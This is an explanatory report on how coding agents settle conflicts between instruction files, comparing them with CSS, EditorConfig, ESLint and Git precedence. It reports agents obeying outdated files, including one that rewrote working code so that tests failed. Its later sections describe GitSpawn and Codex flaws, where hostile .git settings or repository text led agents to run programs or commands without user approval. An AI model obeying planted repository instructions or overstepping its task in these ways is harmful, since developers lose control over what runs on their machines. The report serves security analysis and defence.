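When an instruction file contradicts the existing code, agents usually follow the file. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written engineering standard and working code that did the opposite. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every contested decision, even when it prescribed the worse practice, such as storing money as floating-point numbers, which can cause rounding errors. In another comparison, agents used the better practice every time with a correct standard, 33% of the time with only the code, and never with an outdated standard. For these conventions at least, deleting an outdated file would be better than keeping it.

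Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently used one convention and the instruction file prescribed another. For example, a file might tell the agent to report progress with Python's print function when every existing module used the logging library. Other projects swapped the two conventions, so that a model's default preference would not favour either side. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol.

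In the first 160 runs, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies but still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices in those runs. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two replies. In 20 of its 80 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

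The researchers added one sentence to the developer's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. They then repeated all 160 runs. This time, 91.4% of choices followed the code. Both agents reported the conflicts they found in every run, and neither rewrote existing code. The tests passed in all 160 runs, up from 89.4% of the original runs.

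The sentence was in the broader file, which both tools load first. If the nearer or later text always won, the model would have followed the project's outdated line instead. The sentence had the advantage of describing the exact situation and explaining how to resolve it, while the project file only named a convention. Still, the result shows that clear wording can outweigh position. A developer could try the same approach by writing in the personal file that no repository file may waive the question about dependencies. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a supplier could put a similar sentence in its own file.

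Xu and Wu attribute the file's advantage to message roles, since the instruction file arrives as a user message and the code as lower-ranked tool output. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the role, and the file also differs from the code in being written as a set of commands. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, the form of the text or the order of reading is responsible. An experiment could investigate this by delivering the same instruction file as tool output, which already happens when Codex has to find a nested file for itself.

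Following the code would also be wrong for some rules. In all of Xu and Wu's projects, the file was the outdated source. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 184 rules, taken from real instruction files, about which parts of a program may import which others. Existing code already broke 33 of the rules (18%) on the day developers wrote them, and nearly all of those 33 stayed broken. These rules often describe the architecture a team wants, so an agent that copied the code would add to what the team is trying to remove. Statements about file and folder locations were much more reliable, with an estimated 2.2% in error.

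### Contradictions in real files

Contradictions within a single file are fairly common. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa et al., 2026) examined the root instruction files of 100 popular repositories. A language model flagged 28 of them as containing conflicting instructions, and a manual check confirmed 16. One file had an instruction to put new components in packages/ui/components and, further down, another to create them in packages/components. The true number may be higher, since the manual check covered only the flagged files. About four in five of the files with a confirmed conflict had at least 200 lines, and Anthropic advises staying under that length.

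A nearest-file rule can't settle any of these conflicts, because both instructions are in the same file. The study did not look at nested files, so it is unknown how often they contradict the root file. Mistakes would also be hard to count, because a nested file that differs from the root file may be a deliberate exception, like the separate test command in OpenAI's payments example. Claude Code now has a command that makes Claude search a project's instruction files for contradictions, but someone still has to decide which are intentional.

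### What a root file against a nested file would add

*OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, says evaluations must include conflict resolution. It describes the instruction sources as having different levels of authority, but a root file and a nested file often share a message role.

A nested file also usually comes later in the prompt than a root file, and its wording is often narrower. The results on position and on user requests give little reason to think that coming later is enough to make the model follow the nested file. Narrower wording may well help, judging by the sentence Xu and Wu added.

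The model may also have been told the rule. Codex's published prompt states that deeper files take precedence, and a model that follows instructions reasonably well might apply this even without a preference for later text. None of these experiments isolates the effect of stating the rule. In the text Xu and Wu reproduce, Claude Code introduces its instruction files by telling the model to follow them "exactly as written", which is impossible when two of them conflict. The nearest-file rule could therefore work better in Codex than in Claude Code, even with identical files in the same order.

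All the conflicts in these experiments were about how to write code. None involved an instruction that removed a safeguard, like the supplier's permission to add dependencies without asking. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model would be more cautious about such a permission than about a naming convention.

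## How do older configuration systems such as CSS and EditorConfig settle conflicts?

In older configuration systems, an ordinary program settles conflicts by fixed steps, so it always obeys the precedence rule and the same settings always produce the same winner. These systems vary widely in how much weight they give to distance. EditorConfig, which sets indentation and similar details in code editors, uses a nearest-file rule much like that of AGENTS.md. CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, uses distance only as a late tie-breaker. ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, merged settings from nested folders for years before its developers abandoned the approach.

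### How a browser sorts conflicting CSS rules

A web page is a tree of elements, such as paragraphs, links and lists. CSS controls their appearance through a finite set of properties, such as colour and font size, each with its own range of possible values. A rule has a selector, which picks out some elements, and one or more declarations, which assign values to properties.

Two declarations conflict when they set the same property on the same element. Etemad, Suzanne and Atkins, in *CSS Cascading and Inheritance Module Level 5*, define the procedure for choosing between them, known as the cascade. The browser sorts the competing declarations by one criterion and moves on to the next only if there is a tie. The full order below includes scope proximity, an addition in the Level 6 draft from the W3C, the consortium that publishes web standards:

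| Step | What the browser compares | Which declaration wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Origin and importance | Whether the page's author, the user or the browser supplied it, and whether it has the mark "!important" | Any important one over any normal one; among normal ones, author, then user, then browser; among important ones, the reverse |
| 2. Context | Whether it comes from the page or from a self-contained component inside it | The page's if normal, the component's if important |
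| 3. Attached styles | Whether it sits directly on the element or reaches it through a selector | The attached one |
| 4. Layers | Which named group of rules the author put it in | The one in the latest layer if normal, in the earliest if important |
| 5. Specificity | How narrowly its selector describes the element | The most specific |
| 6. Scope proximity | How many steps in the page's tree separate the element from the top of the rule's scope | The one with the fewest steps |
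| 7. Order of appearance | Where it comes in the style sheets | The last |

In the first step, a running animation overrides normal declarations but not important ones, and a transition (a gradual change from one value to another) overrides everything.

According to MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers, specificity consists of the numbers of IDs, classes and types in the selector. An ID is a name for a single element, a class is a label that many elements can share, and a type is a kind of element, such as a paragraph. The browser compares the three counts in that order and stops at the first difference.

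University of Minnesota Duluth's *Calculating Specificity* gives an example with two rules for the colour of a paragraph. The paragraph has the class "warning" and sits in a table, inside a general container element called a div:

| Selector | IDs | Classes | Types | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p.warning | 0 | 1 | 1 | Red |
| div table p | 0 | 0 | 3 | Magenta |

The selectors tie on IDs, and the first has more classes, so the paragraph is red. The browser doesn't compare the third count. Adding up the counts would wrongly favor the second selector, since the totals are 2 and 3.

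Specificity is the part of CSS that best matches the reasoning behind the nearest-file rule, because in both cases a narrower instruction is probably an exception to a broader one. But a browser considers specificity only at the fifth step, after it has considered where each declaration came from.

An example in MDN's *Introduction to the CSS cascade* shows the effect of this order. The page author's first style sheet sets the left margin of list items to 0. The author's second style sheet sets it to 3 pixels on screens and, inside a named layer, to 5 pixels. The user's style sheet sets it to 1em (the font size) for items with a particular class. None of these declarations is marked `!important`.

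For an item with that class, viewed on a screen, the browser discards the user's 1em declaration at the first step because normal author declarations beat normal user ones. It discards the 5-pixel declaration at the fourth step because declarations outside any layer count as the last layer. The remaining two have equal specificity and no scope, so the later one wins and the margin is 3 pixels. The user's selector was the most specific of the four (0-1-0 against 0-0-1), but the browser discarded that declaration before comparing specificity.

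### Nearness as a tie-breaker

Scope proximity is the part of CSS most similar to the nearest-file rule. A scope is a part of the page's tree, and an author can write rules that apply only inside it. In an example from the W3C's draft, links are dark magenta inside a light-coloured section and plum inside a dark one. Both rules use the same simple selector for links and have a specificity of 0-0-1, because the selector that defines the scope doesn't add to it.

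Suppose an author puts a light section inside a dark one, and the light section has a paragraph with a link. Both rules apply to the link. If the browser went straight from specificity to order of appearance, the rule for dark sections would win because it comes second in the style sheet, and the link would be plum. With scope proximity, the browser counts two steps from the link up to the light section and three up to the dark one, so the rule for light sections wins, which is presumably what the author wanted.

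Suzanne explains that this priority for nearer scopes is one purpose of scoped styles. Specificity still outranks proximity, though. If the rule for dark sections also named a class that the link has, its specificity would be 0-1-1 and it would win from any distance. The W3C removed a "strong" form of scope proximity from an earlier version of the draft. A sentence elsewhere in the draft still describes proximity as counting regardless of specificity, but the sorting order clearly puts specificity first.

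### Why "!important" reverses the order

In CSS, the page author's styles override the reader's by default. The reasoning, according to CSS-Tricks, a website about web design, is that browsers provide readable defaults, users set their preferences, and authors then supply the intended design. Codex, Cursor and Zed use a similar order, in which project instructions take precedence over a developer's saved preferences.

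By default, a page author's styles override the user's, which would be a serious problem for someone who needs large text or strong contrast to read. Such a user can add "!important" to a declaration in their own style sheet. CSS reverses the order of origins for important declarations, so the user's override the author's and the browser's override both. Without this reversal, the author could also add "!important" and win again.

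The Level 5 specification works through a case with several declarations for paragraphs (pt is a unit of font size):

| Property | User's style sheet | Author's style sheet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indent of the first line | 1em, important | 1.5em, important | 1em |
| Font style | Italic, important | Normal, important | Italic |
| Font size | 18pt | 12pt, important; 24pt | 12pt |

The user's values apply for the first two properties because both sides marked their declarations as important. The user's font size does not apply because the user didn't mark it as important.

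Etemad and colleagues describe the aim as a balance of power between authors and users, and say that users' important rules win for accessibility reasons. Suzanne writes that the reversal also lets browsers "define what is out of bounds". W3C's *Assigning property values, Cascading, and Inheritance*, part of the older CSS 2 standard, already includes the three origins and the reversal.

In the three-file example, this system would give the developer's personal file the user origin and the maintainers' and supplier's files the author origin. If neither instruction were marked important, the supplier's permission to add dependencies would still override the developer's wish to be asked. But if the developer marked "ask before adding a dependency" as important, it would override the supplier's permission, even if the supplier had marked that as important too.

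AGENTS.md has no equivalent. Anyone can write "IMPORTANT" in an instruction file, but no program then sorts the instructions by who supplied them, so the word has only whatever effect it has on the model. A developer and a supplier who both use it are back where they started. (A later section covers locks and permissions that a harness can enforce.)

### What CSS knows about who wrote a rule

A browser infers a style sheet's origin from the channel it arrived through, without checking who wrote it. User styles come from the browser's settings or a file the user has chosen, and author styles come with the page. This works because the channels are separate, so a website cannot use its own style sheet to add a declaration to the user's. Codex and Claude Code, by contrast, give personal and project files the same message role.

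Many pages import style sheets that outside companies wrote, and these belong to the author origin too, because an imported style sheet takes the origin of the one that imported it. According to the W3C's draft, the cascade treats style sheets from other websites the same as the page's own. In the example, CSS would therefore place the supplier in a different origin from the developer but in the same origin as the maintainers.

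Layers partly make up for this. An author can import an outside library into a named layer, and the author's own unlayered normal declarations will then override the library's, regardless of specificity. In an example from the Level 5 specification, an unlayered rule with a specificity of 0-0-1 beats a layered rule with 0-1-1. The person who imports the outside code therefore decides how much weight its rules get, whereas under the nearest-file rule the supplier's file automatically ranks highest in its folder.

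In CSS, a page's normal declarations override those of a self-contained component inside it, which is the opposite of the nearest-file rule. This lets the component's author supply defaults that whoever uses the component can change.

In CSS, marking declarations as important reverses the usual order of precedence among layers and components, as well as among origins. An important declaration in an early layer therefore beats an important one in the page's own unlayered rules, so an outside library can still impose a style on the page that imports it. The library can't override a style that the user has marked as important, because the browser compares origins before layers.

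### How EditorConfig finds and merges settings

EditorConfig helps people who use different editors format a shared project the same way. A file named .editorconfig contains sections, each with a file name pattern followed by settings such as "indent_size = 4".

According to EditorConfig's specification, a program looks for .editorconfig files in the folder of the file being edited and then in every folder above it. It stops at the top of the file system or at an .editorconfig file with the line "root = true". The program then applies the matching sections from the farthest file to the nearest, reading each file from top to bottom. A later value replaces an earlier one for the same setting, so the nearest file overrides the others only on the settings it includes, and the remaining settings carry over from files farther away. The value "unset" cancels a setting without replacing it, which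 leaves the choice to the editor.

EditorConfig always measures distance from the edited file, regardless of the folder in which the developer opened the editor. "Nearest" therefore has only one meaning, unlike in Codex, where it has two.

Suppose that each of the three authors in the example also has an .editorconfig file, that all the settings apply to every file name, and that the repository is somewhere inside the developer's home folder. The developer opens vendor/payments/charge.py, a file in the Python language:

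| Setting | Developer (home folder) | Maintainers (repository root) | Supplier (vendor/payments) | Result | Result if the maintainers add "root = true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| indent_style | space | space | tab | tab | tab |
| indent_size | 2 | 4 | – | 4 | 4 |
| tab_width | – | – | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| insert_final_newline | – | true | – | true | true |
| trim_trailing_whitespace | true | – | – | true | Editor's default |

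With "root = true" in the maintainers' file, the search stops before it reaches the developer's home folder. This changes the result only in the last row, because the nearer files already set every other property in the developer's file.

None of the three authors asked for the resulting mix of tabs and spaces. The supplier wanted tabs eight columns wide but did not specify the size of an indentation level, so the maintainers' setting of four columns still applied. The editor should use tabs where they fit, but an eight-column tab does not fit into four columns, so the first level of indentation is four spaces and the second is a single tab. EditorConfig's specification describes this result with a Python example, although code indented that way does not run in Python 3.

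The supplier could also put "root = true" in its own file. The search would then end in vendor/payments, so the maintainers' settings would have no effect there. A nearer file can therefore block every broader one, even on settings it doesn't mention. The maintainers can't prevent this by changing their own file.

### Why the nearest file does little harm in EditorConfig

The supplier can control only formatting. EditorConfig's specification defines nine keys. One is "root", and the other eight cover indentation, line endings, character encoding, the language for spell checking, and blank space at the ends of lines and files. Each key has defined values. For example, the indentation style is either a tab or a space, and the encoding is one of five.

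Editor plugins must ignore keys they don't recognise and values they don't support. If the supplier added "add_dependencies = without_asking" to its .editorconfig file, a plugin that follows the specification would ignore it.

When the rule picks the wrong file, the usual result is badly formatted code. A mistake can occasionally break something, as the Python example shows, but the developer will probably notice the first time they run the program. Such mistakes are also fairly easy to reverse. The nearest file's author is often the right person to decide on formatting.

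This safety depends on what programs do with the settings. EditorConfig's parser must pass on every well-formed setting, including keys that the specification doesn't define, so another tool could give an extra key its own meaning. If that tool ran the key's value as a command, the same nearest-file rule would be dangerous. EditorConfig is therefore good evidence that the rule works for formatting, but it provides little evidence about how the rule would work for anything else.

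Prose instructions are not limited to a fixed set of subjects or values. An AGENTS.md file can cover indentation, tests, passwords or when to ask for approval, and the model may act on all of it.

Conflicts between prose instructions are also harder to detect. Two EditorConfig settings conflict when they give the same key different values, and two CSS declarations conflict when they set the same property on the same element. A program can check for both without understanding what the settings are for. "Run the full test suite before finishing" and "Skip the tests here" have no shared key. The second could replace the first, make an exception for one folder, or mean only that the agent needn't run tests while it is still editing. The model has to decide which reading is right before it can apply any rule about the nearest file.

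For the same reason, nobody can override a prose file one setting at a time. A supplier's paragraph might contain a useful build command, a formatting preference and permission to skip approval, and only the model's interpretation of the text separates them.

### Why ESLint stopped merging settings by folder

ESLint has many more options than EditorConfig. Users can turn checks on or off, choose whether a problem counts as an error or a warning, and install plugins that add more checks. In 2022, ESLint's team published a frank account of what happened when these options could be set in many folders.

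When ESLint was released in 2013, it looked for .eslintrc files in the same folder as the code it was checking and in each folder above, then merged them. If the files conflicted, the nearest one won. According to ESLint (2022), this made it easy to change the rules for one folder, which JSHint, an older tool, could not do.

The most common complaint about the merging was that ESLint applied settings from a forgotten .eslintrc file somewhere above the project. The team added a "root" option that stopped the search, much like EditorConfig's, and began to include it automatically in newly generated files, which reduced the confusion somewhat. ESLint's *Configuration Files* documentation for version 8 still warned that searching all parent folders "can sometimes lead to unexpected results".

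A forgotten CLAUDE.md above the repository can cause the same problem in Claude Code. Codex usually stops searching at the Git root, which works roughly like a built-in "root" setting.

ESLint's other additions made the merging harder to follow. One option let a configuration file import another, and a later option let it set different rules for files matching a pattern. The team then allowed imports within those pattern-specific settings, which meant working out how two sets of patterns combined. A configuration that built on another could change only a check's severity, such as from error to warning, and the check would keep its old options. If the new configuration listed any options, however, they replaced the old ones.

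According to the ESLint team's account, by early 2019 nobody fully understood how ESLint calculated a file's final settings, and the team was becoming afraid to change that code. The proposal to start again split the team almost evenly and took 18 months of revision and debate. The team concluded that it should have dropped folder merging when it introduced imports, which served many of the same purposes.

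ESLint (2022) describes the replacement, "flat config". A project has one configuration file containing a list of entries, each with an optional pattern for the files it covers. ESLint merges the matching entries from top to bottom, with later entries overriding earlier ones. If the first entry makes a missing semicolon an error in .js and .cjs files, and the second makes it a warning in .js files, it remains an error only in .cjs files. An entry can still apply to a single folder, but the exception is now in the same file as the general rule, so anyone editing one can see the other.

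### The return of the nearest file

Flat config became the standard system in ESLint version 9, which at first searched for the configuration file from the working directory instead of from the code it was checking. ESLint (2024) acknowledged that, as a result, repositories with several projects could no longer keep a separate configuration in each project and check everything with one command from the root. Codex has a similar limitation with instruction files.

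The ESLint team first offered, as an experiment, a configuration search that starts from the file being checked. This would help these repositories and give the same results wherever the user ran ESLint. Version 10, released in February 2026, made this search the default and removed the old .eslintrc system (ESLint, 2026).

ESLint went back to using the nearest configuration file, but without merging it with those in parent directories. According to the current edition of ESLint's *Configuration Files*, ESLint searches upwards from the file being checked and stops at the first configuration file it finds. That file alone supplies the project's settings, so its author has to import any rules from the broader project explicitly.

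This suggests that much of the unpredictability came from combining several files, some of which people did not know about, and less of it from preferring the nearest one. The case against merging is not conclusive, since it rests on one team's account, and that team was divided. Some of ESLint's worst problems had other causes, especially the way it located plugins, which prompted the most requests for help. EditorConfig still merges files by folder, though it has far fewer settings to combine.

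The comparison suggests that the outcome of conflicts between instruction files will be hard to predict. ESLint always calculated a definite result from settings with defined meanings, yet its own developers struggled to predict that result. Codex and Claude Code leave the model to resolve conflicts, and they produce no final list of settings that a developer could inspect.

Choosing one file makes the result easier to predict, but it doesn't make the file's author more trustworthy. If the supplier puts an ESLint configuration in vendor/payments, it replaces the maintainers' rules for that folder, and the supplier can turn off every check there. The configuration file is also normally a JavaScript program, so ESLint runs the supplier's code to read the settings. The person running ESLint can avoid this by naming a configuration file on the command line, which turns off the search for configuration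 files.

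## How does Git treat settings that come with a repository?

Git gives precedence to the more local setting, much like the nearest-file rule, and some of its settings can start a program. Git is therefore a closer comparison for coding agents than CSS or EditorConfig. Since 2022, Git's developers have restricted what a repository can set, because a stranger may have written its settings. Coding agents run Git constantly, often before the user has typed anything, and in 2026 several turned out to be exposed to settings that those restrictions don't cover.

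### Five layers, and the last value wins

Debian's *git-config.adoc*, the copy of Git's manual page that comes with the Linux distribution Debian, lists five layers of settings. Git reads them in a fixed order, and if two layers give different values for the same setting, it uses the last one. Suppose a developer called Ana has an e-mail address in three of the layers. Git stores this address with every change she makes:

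| Layer, in reading order | Where the setting is | Who usually writes it | Ana's e-mail setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A file for the whole computer | An administrator | staff@company.example |
| Global | A file in the developer's home folder | The developer | ana@home.example |
| Local | .git/config, inside the repository | The developer | ana@company.example |
| Worktree | A file for one working copy of the repository | The developer | – |
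| Command | Environment variables, or an option on one command | Whoever starts Git, which may be another program | – |

In this repository, Git uses ana@company.example. In any other repository that doesn't set an address, it uses ana@home.example. The administrator's address would apply only if Ana had none in her global file. If she adds an address to a single command, Git uses that address for that command.

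The worktree layer is for people who keep several working copies of one repository, and Git reads it only if the local file turns it on. The last-value rule has exceptions. Some settings can hold several values, and Git uses all of them from every layer. A few can be set for a particular web address, and Git uses the value whose address matches best, much as CSS prefers the more specific selector.

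Git's order is similar to the one Codex uses for instruction files. In both, a developer's saved preferences rank below the project's, but their direct requests rank above everything else. Unlike Codex, Git compares the values itself and discards the lower-ranked one. It can also list every setting with the file and layer it came from, which Codex and Claude Code can't do, so Ana could find out in seconds why her home address isn't being used.

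Git's layers also don't follow the folder tree. An ordinary subfolder has no settings file of its own, so if the supplier's code in vendor/payments was copied into the maintainers' repository as plain files, the supplier can't change how Git behaves there.

The exception is a subfolder that is its own repository. Git looks for a .git folder in the working directory and then in each folder above, and uses the first one it finds. If vendor/payments contained its own .git folder, Git would use the supplier's local settings for any command run there. Codex would presumably also treat vendor/payments as the project root and not look for instruction files above it, so it would not load the maintainers' AGENTS.md.

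### Cloning leaves the other side's settings behind

Developers usually get a repository by cloning it, which downloads its files and their history from another computer. An ordinary clone does not copy the source repository's .git/config, as OpenAI notes in the security record *CVE-2026-19592* (OpenCVE, 2026). Git creates a new .git/config on the developer's computer and saves later changes to settings there unless the developer specifies another layer.

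The local layer therefore normally contains the developer's exceptions to their own general preferences. It makes most sense for the nearer setting to take precedence in this case, because the same person wrote both.

AGENTS.md files are ordinary files in the repository, so every clone includes them. Someone who clones a stranger's project gets the stranger's instructions for the agent but not their Git settings.

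The protection depends on how the developer received the repository. If someone sends the whole folder as an archive, or copies it to a shared drive or a USB stick, the copy includes the .git folder and the sender's settings. Git then ranks those settings as if the developer had written them. Git can report which file a value came from, but it doesn't record who wrote that file.

### Settings that a repository cannot supply

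Git applies certain settings only if they come from protected configuration, its manual's term for the system, global and command layers. Such a setting has no effect in a repository's local file.

Git's *Documentation*, which defined the term in 2022, bases the distinction on whether Git could reasonably protect the user by ignoring a layer. An attacker who can write to the system or global file, or control the command line, can already do plenty of damage without Git, so ignoring those layers would gain very little. But an outsider can control the local and worktree layers fairly easily. On some shared computers, for example, a user without administrator rights can create a repository in a folder above everyone else's work.

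This is a rule about authority, as the first section defines it. Git ignores the local value even if no other layer mentions the setting, rather than comparing it with a global value to see which is more specific. In the three-file example, a rule like Git's would reject the supplier's permission to add dependencies even if no other file conflicted with it, because the file it came from has no authority to grant it.

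Protected configuration is less flexible than "!important" in CSS, which lets users choose which of their preferences a page cannot override. Git's developers decide which settings to protect, and most are not protected. Users can't use the global file to stop repositories from changing the unprotected ones.

### Why Git began to check who owns a folder

In April 2022, the Git project released a fix for a flaw in how Git searches for a repository. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) explains that on a computer with several users, one user could create a .git folder in a shared location above another user's working directory. If the second user ran Git outside any repository of their own, Git would search upwards, find that folder and use its settings. Since some settings make Git run a program, the first user could run code from the second user's account.

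The second user didn't need to type a Git command. Many developers have a command prompt that runs Git in the background to show the state of the current repository. The release announcement, quoted by the news site LWN in *Git security fixes released*, mentions such prompts, and GitHub warned that Visual Studio and other tools also run Git in the background.

From version 2.35.2, Git stops its upward search when it reaches a folder that belongs to a different user. A setting called safe.directory lets people make exceptions, such as for a folder that a team shares. Git honours this setting only in protected configuration, because otherwise a repository's own settings could mark it as safe.

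Git checks which account on the computer owns the folder. None of the other systems discussed so far checks anything about the person behind a file. Git's check is still rough, because if a developer unpacks an archive from a stranger, the files normally belong to the developer's account and the check passes.

### Bare repositories inside ordinary ones

Cloning a repository leaves its own settings behind, but the clone can still include settings from a bare repository stored inside it. A bare repository has no working copy, only what would normally be inside the .git folder, including a settings file. If someone stores one in a subfolder of an ordinary repository, its contents count as project files, so a clone copies them. A developer who then runs Git inside that subfolder is using a stranger's settings.

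Git's developers responded in July 2022 by introducing safe.bareRepository on the Git mailing list. The setting has two values, "all" and "explicit". With "all", Git works with any bare repository it finds, as it always had. With "explicit", it uses a bare repository only if the user names it through a command-line option or an environment variable. The developers reasoned that a user who names a repository knows which one they are using. They considered a "never" value too restrictive, and thought a value that blocked only embedded bare repositories might one day make a good default.

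Git's developers kept "all" as the default to avoid breaking existing work. In April 2026, Schindelin proposed a patch (*safe.bareRepository*, 2026) that would change the default to "explicit" in Git 3.0, arguing that attackers can far too easily trick users into cloning a repository with a bare repository embedded in it. In August 2026, the developers were still preparing version 2.56, so most people would not get the safer default for some time.

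This setting, too, counts only in protected configuration, and the patch includes a test of this. The test puts "explicit" in the global file and "all" in the bare repository's own file. Under the ordinary rule the local value would win, but the test requires Git to refuse to work with the repository. Here a broader layer locks a value so that a nearer one can't override it.

### GitSpawn: eight flaws in seven agents

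On 1 September 2026, the security company Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws in seven command-line coding agents, under the name GitSpawn. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), the agents ran Git in the background to check which version of the project the user was working on and which files had changed. Git read the folder's local settings as usual. One of Git's performance settings names a helper program that Git runs whenever it needs to know which files have changed. Whoever prepared the folder could therefore choose a program that would run on the developer's computer.

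The program ran with the developer's privileges, outside the agent's sandbox and without a request for approval. Harnesses normally ask for approval when the model tries to run a command, but here the harness itself had started Git, so that check didn't apply. Manifold wrote in summary, "The vulnerability is not in the model, or in anything new." No instruction file was involved.

Besides Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, the affected agents were goose, an open-source agent, Hermes Agent from Nous Research, Qwen Code from Alibaba and Grok Build from xAI. Manifold retested the unfixed ones on the day it published:

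| Agent | When the program could run | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Main flaw fixed by version 2.1.196; a second one, in a review feature, still present in 2.1.252 |
| Codex | While Codex collected information about the repository | Fixed in version 0.131.0 of the command-line tool |
| Cursor | During background Git calls | Fixed |
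| goose | When the user started a code review, before any contact with the model | Fixed in version 1.44.0 |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Still present in 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | Before the user had signed in | Still present in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | At the user's first keystroke | Still present in 1.0.13 |

Manifold withheld the name of the setting behind one of the eight flaws, according to Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026). At the end of September, Digital Matters advised Claude Code users to run version 2.1.265 or later and still counted one Claude Code flaw as unresolved.

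All of these flaws require the folder to arrive with its .git folder intact. According to Manifold, "Cloning a hostile URL does nothing, and neither does fetch or pull." (Fetching and pulling are ways to update a clone.) That excludes the most common way of obtaining a stranger's code. But the risk is routine for web agencies, which, according to Digital Matters, often inherit a client's old site as a folder because the client never had a repository address to give them.

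The findings are well supported because several groups reached them separately. The goose project credits an individual researcher, Francisco Rosales, with finding its flaw, and OpenAI credits outside researchers with finding the flaws in Codex. There is less evidence that attackers have used these flaws. In early September, OpenCVE rated the Codex flaw 7.3 out of 10 for severity but put the chance of exploitation below 1%, and the US government's catalogue of known exploited flaws did not include it.

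### OpenAI's three records

OpenAI published three security records for Codex on the same day. Only two are examples of the same problem, although The Hacker News treats all three that way.

The first, which OpenCVE reproduces, closely matches GitSpawn. Codex gathered information about a repository without turning off the local setting that names a helper program. OpenAI fixed this in the command-line tool and the desktop app, and advised anyone who had not updated to avoid archives or copied folders that might contain someone else's Git settings.

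The second record, Enginsight's *CVE-2026-19593*, concerns only the desktop app. When a user opened a folder, the app inspected it with Git, and different local settings could then start a program. The app showed no trust prompt, and the model was not involved. Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs found the flaw, and OpenAI received the report on 2 June, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026). Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers break into widely used software for prizes.

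The third record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), describes a fault in the check Codex uses to decide which commands are safe to run without asking. The check misread certain commands for PowerShell, a command-line program that comes with Windows. Instructions in an outsider's repository could lead Codex to run a file-writing Git command without asking the user. If the command changed Codex's settings, Codex could start a program the outsider chose the next time it loaded them. On macOS and Linux, the sandbox could block the change.

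This third flaw is the most relevant to instruction files because it worked only if the model followed text from the repository. The other two worked regardless of what the model did. Version 0.131.0 of the command-line tool fixed both the first and third flaws.

### Why Git's protections did not help

Each of Git's protections covers a slightly different case from GitSpawn. Cloning would have omitted the harmful settings, but the folder arrived as copied files. The ownership check generally passes because the developer's own account unpacked those files. The safe.bareRepository setting doesn't help even at its stricter value, since Schindelin's patch doesn't affect ordinary .git folders.

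Protected configuration might have helped, but it doesn't include the setting that names the helper program. Git honours that setting in the local layer, where developers have good reasons to use it, such as speeding up one very large repository. A developer also can't solve the problem by turning the helper off in their global file because, as Digital Matters notes, the repository's own setting overrides the global one. The override follows from the rule that the last value wins, which is convenient when Ana sets her e-mail address.

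The command layer outranks the local one, so a harness could override the setting on each Git call it makes in the background, without any action by the user or the model.

However, the harness's developers have to know which settings to override. The second Codex record involved different settings from the first, and Manifold's warning is general: "Any setting that names a program can run it." In goose, the review feature already passed an option to Git on each call, but that option affected only how Git prints file names. Developers also have to update any list of dangerous settings whenever Git adds another.

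Later changes to an agent can also undo the protection. Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had stopped Claude Code from running one Git command before the trust prompt in version 2.0.34, released in November 2025, but a related problem remained. Manifold then found the original behaviour again in a version from June 2026. Sonar also found the same mistake in older releases of Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains code editors, whose makers fixed it years earlier. Developers probably keep reintroducing the problem because running Git early is useful and looks harmless.

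Git's developers could go further and accept program names only from protected configuration. People who rely on a helper in one repository would have to move that setting to their global file. This need not be a great loss, because a global file can already include extra settings for particular repositories. But it would break many existing setups, and the slow change to safe.bareRepository suggests the developers would be reluctant to do it soon.

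### The four systems compared

EditorConfig's fixed vocabulary keeps a bad setting from doing much harm. Git's settings also have defined names and meanings, but some of them accept programs as values, so a fixed vocabulary is not enough. The risk depends on the worst that any permitted value can do, and for an instruction file that depends on the harness. A Git setting can start a program by itself, while a sentence in AGENTS.md can do so only if the model reads it and acts on it. But the sentence arrives with every clone, and AGENTS.md has no equivalent of Git's protected configuration.

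| | CSS | EditorConfig | Git | Nearest-file rule for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write the winning layer? | The page's author for normal styles; the user for important ones, unless the browser sets its own | Whoever wrote the file nearest to the edited file | Whoever starts the command; otherwise whoever wrote the local settings, usually the developer but sometimes the sender of a copied folder | The user, in the chat; otherwise whoever wrote the nearest instruction file, including an outside supplier |
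| Is the vocabulary fixed? | Yes | Yes, nine keys with defined values | Mostly, but some values name programs | No, any text is allowed |
| Can an upper layer lock a value? | Yes, by marking it as important | No, and a nearer file can shut out the upper ones completely | Only for settings restricted to protected configuration; the command layer can override others for one command | No, the rule has no lock, though some harnesses enforce separate settings |
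| What is the worst a setting can do? | Make a page unreadable or misleading, or leak some of its contents through requests to other sites | Produce badly formatted code that occasionally fails to run | Run a program with all of the developer's privileges | Lead the model to do anything the harness permits, including running commands |

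## Which precedence designs let untrusted code gain authority?

Git ignores certain settings if they come from a repository, but coding agents don't ignore prose instructions for that reason. The influence of a stranger's instruction file therefore depends on when the harness loads it and how highly it ranks. Researchers have published a test or a real attack for each of six design features that increase this influence. Most of these features are deliberate and useful, which makes them hard to remove.

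The table applies the six designs to the three-file example, where the supplier's file in vendor/payments contains instructions to skip the tests and add dependencies without asking. Each of the tools uses at least one of these designs.

| Design feature | Effect in the example | Tools that avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider can write the nearest file | The supplier's permission ranks above the developer's saved rule | Zed, if the developer opens the repository's root |
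| Files load when the agent reads a folder | The permission reaches the model once the agent opens the payment code | Codex, Zed |
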